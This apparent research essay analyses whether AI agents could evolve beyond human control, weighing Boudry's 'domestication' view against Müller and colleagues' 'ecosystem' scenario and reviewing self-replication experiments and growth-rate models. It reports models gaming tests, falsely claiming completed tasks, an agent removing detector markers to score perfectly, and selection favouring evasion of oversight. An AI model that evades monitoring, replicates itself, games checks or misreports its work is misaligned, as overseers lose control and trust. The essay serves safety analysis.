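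Their test for domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Many dog breeds have become meek and obedient because owners killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. AI models are domesticated in this sense, since people decide which ones to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself.

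Domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Controlling reproduction also does not guarantee that people get what they want. In Harris's model, deceptive programs can take over even though people set the fitness of every program.

Market competition could still produce AI systems that nobody intended. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets. Airline customers valued safety, regulators enforced it, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They admit that AI is different because it has many more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and because engineers don't understand its inner workings. But breeders also worked for centuries without knowing about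 genes, and they still produced docile dogs, despite occasional failures such as poisonous potatoes.

A system that recognises tests and hides the traits people want to remove is a more difficult problem for the comparison. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That answers an argument about deliberate deceit, but the organisms that Ofria tested in Avida had no motives to hide, and selection still favoured those that stopped copying during the test. Boudry and Friederich's stronger reply is that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to increase over many generations without developers ever responding effectively. The question then is how quickly selfishness increases compared with how quickly developers respond.

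Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AIs that copy themselves without human supervision, vary, and compete for computing power or money over many generations. They think such AIs would probably evolve to be selfish and dominant. This scenario, which they call "going feral", might begin with an accidental escape or with someone deliberately setting up the competition. They add that a highly intelligent AI in this position might plan its own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

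### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take the possibility of escape more seriously in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. They consider AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

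Boudry responded in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and, at greater length, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes many of the paper's main passages. The evidence for breeder scenarios comes from current engineering, where developers already improve prompts and whole models through repeated rounds of variation and selection, a method dating to the genetic algorithms of the 1960s. People choose the tests and decide which variants to keep.

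The evidence for ecosystem scenarios comes from systems such as Tierra, where parasites evolved although nobody rewarded parasitism. These experiments show what can happen when programs control their own reproduction inside a simulated computer, but not how likely AI agents are to gain that control outside one.

Müller and colleagues think some current methods are getting closer to natural selection. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether that version is viable and interesting. As the agents get better at writing code, they can also get better at producing successors. Boudry replies that an agent's chance of reproducing depends largely on its scores on two sets of programming problems that people selected. By his criterion the agents are still domesticated. But a language model now supplies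 the variation, while people still set the criteria for fitness.

### Why breeding for intelligence may be different

Müller and colleagues also doubt that a breeder's control would last. Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for larger stalks, and neither trait helped the animal or plant escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and control depends on humans having more of it.

The Price equation can make this precise. Suppose that a system's number of successors is c/50, where *c* is its score on a test of ability and the average score is 50. Average fitness is then 1. Let *e* be the system's skill at evading oversight, which nobody rewards. With faithful copying, average skill changes by

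Δē = Cov(c, e)/50

If both scores have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 50, so evasion skill rises by one point per generation while ability rises by two. If the correlation is zero, as it presumably was for milk, evasion skill does not change. These numbers are invented, but developers could estimate the correlation for real systems.

Boudry objects that a system can be capable without tending to escape. Developers have selected chess computers for ability for decades, and nobody has found them harder to control. The example shows that this separation is possible, but it is less reassuring about agents that write software, because skill at finding flaws in computer systems, unlike skill at chess, has an obvious use in evading oversight.

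He also thinks that a desire for survival or dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But harmful behaviour can evolve much sooner and without any desires. In Tierra, parasites usually evolved within around ten generations. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, similarly points out that the rabies virus manipulates its hosts without any intelligence.

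A further problem is that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an agent are running and one is a variant that is harder to find. Each clean-up removes 99 percent of ordinary copies, but the variant and its descendants each have a 50 percent chance of surviving. The ratio of variants to ordinary copies then rises fiftyfold each time on average. If the population regrows after every clean-up and the variant does not die out by chance, variants make up about 86 percent of the population after four clean-ups.

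Müller and colleagues conclude that people must keep absolute and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, but the example does not quite require that. If the four clean-ups happened too quickly for copies to regrow, the expected number of survivors would be about 0.07, so the whole population would probably be gone. Imperfect control favours variants that escape it, but it can still succeed if it removes copies faster than they multiply.

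Boudry expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently. He cites computer viruses, which people have fought for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and parasites, which rarely wipe out their hosts. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree more about how close the danger is than about what to prohibit.

### What evidence would decide between them?

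The disagreement is partly about the unit of selection. Hendrycks counts designs, since in his view a design can spread when competitors imitate it. Müller and colleagues include prompts as well as whole models. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's view that in machine learning "selection operates on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. Boudry infers that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its success does not affect its future copies.

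That inference is premature. Organisms do not copy themselves whole either, but their behaviour affects which genes reach the next generation. If a company used customers' ratings to decide which weights to develop further, weights that produced flattering falsehoods could spread in the same way.

Researchers could test this by recording which weights, prompts and agent designs descend from which, and checking whether behaviour in use predicts the number of descendants. Boudry is wrong about the missing feedback if versions that successfully mislead users have more descendants than equally capable honest ones, and right if only price and measured ability matter. The behaviour might also stay with a company when it changes models, in which case what persists is a business practice.

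The parties also disagree about who sets fitness. Müller and colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published the weights. Even if the original company selects for docility, later users may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but with many breeders, some of them malicious. Dog breeds also came from thousands of people with different tastes, and he thinks this variety among breeders makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish.

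But people can select a trait without meaning to. Boudry himself describes current models as annoyingly sycophantic and attributes this to pressure for helpful, obedient systems. A forecast depends less on whether a person made each choice than on whether the choices favour traits that people would reject if they understood them.

It would help to know whether agents with weaker constraints gain users from equally capable agents at the same price, as Hendrycks's account of the market predicts, or lose users to them, as the comparison with aviation predicts. Evidence for the ecosystem scenario would be copies that keep multiplying after everyone responsible for them has tried to stop them. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cited the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had already collapsed. The intrusion shows that agents can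 act outside their developers' control, but to show that they had gone feral in an evolutionary sense, we would also need evidence of descendants that inherited differences in how well they spread.

The remaining dispute is over how quickly people correct bad variants. Boudry says that AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, and he cites Will Rinehart's observation that models' scores on alignment tests keep improving. Müller and colleagues reply that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of finding no failures. If the system then performs a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day. Boudry accepts that evaluation will probably be limited in this way, but notes that animal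 breeders have always had the same limitation.

The comparison with animals leaves out the speed of reproduction. Suppose a harmful trait gives its carriers 2 percent more copies per generation than other systems, and developers remove 30 percent of the carriers every three months. With one generation a week, the ratio of carriers to other systems falls by about 9 percent every three months. With one generation a day, the ratio more than quadruples over the same period, and developers would have to remove about 84 percent of the carriers each time to keep the ratio from rising.

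Studies of correction should therefore measure how long developers take to notice harmful behaviour, how much it spreads in the meantime, and whether it returns in later versions. Better scores on alignment tests are weaker evidence, because a model that recognises a test can pass it without behaving better elsewhere. A falling rate of harmful incidents per million tasks in ordinary use would support Boudry, particularly if rare failures also became less frequent. If test scores improved while the incident rate stayed the same or rose, Müller and colleagues would have the better case.

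## Which terms have been measured for AI agents?

To know whether developers could remove copies of an AI agent faster than the copies multiply, we need the agent's copying rate and its loss rate. The copying rate is itself a product of two numbers:

copies made per day = attempts per day × chance that an attempt succeeds

Most experiments so far have measured only the chance that an attempt at self-copying succeeds. Researchers tell a model to copy itself and count how often it succeeds, so they learn little about how often it would try without being told.

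### Early tests of copying

Researchers at Fudan University reported one of the first tests in December 2024. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, they gave two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software for operating a computer and told them to replicate themselves. Over ten trials, one model produced a separate working copy 50 percent of the time and the other 90 percent.

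The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, deploying them on another computer, getting money or computing power, and keeping access to the new computer without coming back under human control. The institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the families, and on nine when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted.

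Allowing ten attempts is a generous standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7 percent of single attempts has a 52 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The models also never passed the kind of identity check that financial companies use, and they struggled to set up agents that would keep running.

RepliBench tested the steps separately, but an agent outside a test would have to complete them in sequence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes another test in which an agent found a weakness about 80 percent of the time, exploited it 53 percent of the time, and then copied itself 88 percent of the time using ready-made tools. The chance of completing all three steps is therefore 0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88, or about 37 percent.

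The institute also saw some models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refuse to continue after noticing that their environment was simulated. A low success rate may therefore reflect refusal as well as inability.

In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five tasks, ranging from duplicating a program file to placing a copy in a separate compartment of the same test network. The models succeeded in 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. The researchers also calculated an overall score from success, speed, detectability and use of resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, yet both scored 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but scored 7.58, so we can't use the score as a copying rate. The tasks also stopped after one round of copying, so they did not test whether a copy would make further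 copies.

### Who copied whom?

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published tests of the whole sequence. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the researchers placed models in a controlled network, deliberately left security flaws in the target computers, and instructed the models to use those flaws to copy themselves.

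| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the best success rate had been about 6 percent a year earlier.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could not copy themselves because they had no access to their own weights. In the variation kernel, an Opus parent therefore produces Qwen offspring and no Opus offspring. The 81 percent measures a skill of Opus, not its fitness, and the Qwen offspring do not inherit that skill.

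Suppose every copy gets five attempts before someone removes it. One Opus agent would leave about four Qwen copies. If each Qwen copy succeeded in 33 percent of its attempts, it would leave 1.65 copies on average, and the lineage could grow. At 6 percent it would leave 0.3, and the lineage would soon die out. Palisade showed that a successful copy can repeat the process on a new target, but only in a network that the researchers had made vulnerable. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, told The Guardian that even moderate monitoring in a real company could make the results look much less frightening.

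### Anthropic's test with small devices

The newest experiments, by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, used cheap consumer hardware (Zhou and Freeman, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 12 October 2026). A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced one token every two and a half seconds.

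The researchers tested spreading, which neither of these results involved, on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent running on GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, tried to install a working language model on each one. *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agent reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Four complete successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to over 99 percent.

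GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about a ninetieth as many parameters, rather than a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman warn that a future replicator would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to switch off. The version they tested did have one, the server from which GLM-5.2 directed the copying.

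No other open model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The machines also accepted connections without a login, so the researchers called their result an upper bound on success in the real world. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports an objection from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. He is right that no model reproduced itself across the network. Agency matters less for the growth equations, because an agent that copies itself on instruction multiplies as fast as one that does so on its own initiative, but it does matter for the number of attempts, which the researchers decided.

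Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect one to match the larger GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate, and it relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability rather than skill at copying. Repeating the eight-machine test with a small model in January 2027 would check the forecast. A success would confirm it but would not measure how fast a population would grow.

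### From a doubling time to a growth rate

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time "of days", but nobody observed a population doubling. Tom's Hardware reports that, at the speed of the TV boxes, a model would need an estimated 28 to 51 hours to set up a copy if it were Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours if it were Gemma4-26B-A4B. If every attempt succeeded, no copies disappeared and another device was always available, a population would double in the time it takes to set up a copy, which is three to six days for Gemma. If half the attempts failed after three days' work, the population would grow by half every three days and take about five days to double.

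Suppose that the doubling time is three days. The growth rate is then

*r* = ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.23 per day

A population that doubles every three days would be 1,024 times its original size after 30 days. If it doubled every day, it would be about a billion times its original size, and if it doubled every seven days, about 20 times. A doubling time of "days" therefore covers a wide range of outcomes.

In the birth-death process, this rate is *b* − *d*, the copying rate minus the loss rate, so infinitely many pairs of *b* and *d* give the same value.

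| Copying rate per day, *b* | Loss rate per day, *d* | Growth rate per day | Chance that one founder's lineage dies out | Growth rate if copying slows by a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 4% | 0.15 |
| 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 30% | 0.12 |
| 1.23 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 81% | −0.18 |

An observer who saw only the total number of copies could not tell these populations apart. But a security measure that slowed copying by one-third would leave the first two growing and wipe out the third population. Researchers would need another measurement to separate the copying rate from the death rate. For example, if they released many single founders in a closed test network and 30 percent of the lineages died out, they could combine *d*/*b* = 0.3 with *b* − *d* = 0.23 to get the rates in the second row.

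Researchers also can't work out what a trait does from the growth rate alone. Suppose half the copies have some feature, such as making backups. If both halves grow at 0.23 per day, the feature has no effect on growth. If copies with the feature grow at 0.33 and those without it at 0.13, the whole population also grows at 0.23 at first, but after 30 days copies with the feature outnumber the rest by about 400 to 1. Total growth would speed up in the second case, which would suggest that some trait was under selection. To identify the trait, researchers would have to count copies with and without it separately. They would also have to record births and deaths to learn whether it helps a copy last longer or reproduce faster.

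### How quickly would copies disappear?

Nobody has measured a loss rate for self-copying AI agents. RepliBench and SOCK both include persistence tasks, but these test whether an agent can arrange to keep running. In SOCK, for instance, a monitor logged the agent's actions but did not try to remove the agent.

The nearest figures come from Mirai, a network of consumer devices infected with ordinary malware. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that 92 percent of infections were gone within 14 days when internet providers quarantined affected customers, compared with 74 percent when customers received no notice. If the second figure also covers 14 days and devices recovered at a steady rate, the loss rates were about 0.18 and 0.10 per day.

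If we put these loss rates into the second row of the table, quarantine everywhere would cut the hypothetical replicator's growth rate from 0.23 to about 0.15 per day. The population would still grow, but it would take almost five days to double instead of three. The loss rates come from a different kind of program, so the calculation mainly shows how much growth depends on the loss rate, which nobody has measured for AI agents.

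For a model split across several devices, the loss rate depends on what we count as a copy. Gemma needed 15 TV boxes, each holding a different part of the model. If one box in ten drops out per day and no part has a duplicate, the model loses a part about 1.5 times per day. A copy then lasts 16 hours on average, far less than the 71 hours or more it would need to set up another copy. A replicator could keep duplicates of each part, but then it would need more boxes per copy.

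Copying may raise the loss rate, as it did for variant C in the invented example at the start. O'Reilly pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for each new copy would be very conspicuous. Tom's Hardware makes the same point about home devices, where several machines running one model would also have to exchange data constantly. Estimating this effect would require defenders trying to find the copies, and none of these tests had any.

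### Inherited notes

Exact copies of a weight file provide no variation, but agents can also pass on notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that in a test by Anthropic's researchers, instances of Qwen3.5-9B read notes written by earlier instances, and their success rate rose from 45 to 84 percent by the fifth generation.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring an inherited change that could affect copying. If the chance of making a copy improved by the same factor, a copying rate of 0.33 per day would rise to about 0.62. With losses of 0.10 per day, the growth rate would more than double, from 0.23 to about 0.52.

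But an increase in average success does not show that selection caused the increase. If every generation passed on its notes regardless of how well it had done, the whole improvement would be in the Price equation's transmission term, as it was in the chains of retold texts. We also don't know from this result whether agents would pass on advice about avoiding removal, or whether their successors would follow it.

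### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, Müller and colleagues' main example, has both variation and selection. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described it in 2025. It evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to fix or write software. An agent inherits its code, including its tools, its prompts and the order in which it does things. The language model it calls stays the same throughout.

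Each cycle begins with a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A language model reads the record of how the parent performed on programming problems and proposes one improvement, such as a better way of editing files. The parent then edits its own code to carry out the proposal. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, the system scores it on the problems and adds it to the archive.

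The developers wrote the rule that chooses parents. If *a* is the fraction of problems that an agent solves and *n* is the number of working offspring it already has, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few offspring. An agent that solves 50 percent of the problems and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 percent but has no offspring gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent. This keeps less successful designs available in case they lead to better ones.

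Over 80 cycles, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The researchers also tested one version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, and another that built only on the latest agent instead of keeping an archive. Neither did as well, which is good evidence that self-modification and the archive both helped.

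The system records every parent, offspring and score, so researchers could calculate both terms of the Price equation from its history. But the selection term would largely reflect the formula above, because that formula determines which agents reproduce. The archive never deletes a working agent, so the loss rate is zero and there can be no selection for persistence.

Selection for a score can still favour unwanted behaviour. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rewarded agents when they stopped making up results from tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers' detector relied on. Like the organisms in Ofria's test, it gained from a flaw in the measurement, but people had decided what the measurement was for.

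The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore belongs to Müller and colleagues' breeder scenario. To measure selection in an ecosystem scenario, we would need data on versions that compete without people choosing between them. The simulations of self-spreading prompts did not provide any such data.

### Measured and unmeasured terms

| Term | Has anyone measured it for AI agents? | Under what conditions? | What is missing? |
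|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt at copying succeeds | Yes | Researchers instructed the models and left the targets vulnerable | Success against ordinary defences, for models that copy themselves without outside direction |
| Attempts per day | No, but Anthropic estimated set-up times | Calculated from the speed of a model on 15 TV boxes | How often agents would try without instructions, and how long they would take to find a target |
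| Loss rate | No | The nearest data come from ordinary malware | How quickly defenders remove AI copies, and how many copies fail together |
| Growth rate | No, but Anthropic estimated a doubling time "of days" | No population grew in the tests at this rate | Counts of a population over time, with births and deaths recorded separately |
| Variation and heredity | Partly | Notes passed through five generations, and coding agents that edited their own code | The probability of each kind of change, especially in traits that affect copying or removal |
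| Selection | Only under a rule that developers wrote | The Darwin Gödel Machine chose parents by test score and number of offspring | The effect of a trait on copying and loss when people do not choose the parents |
| Feedback | No | The copying tests had no active defenders | How copying and loss change as the population grows and people respond |
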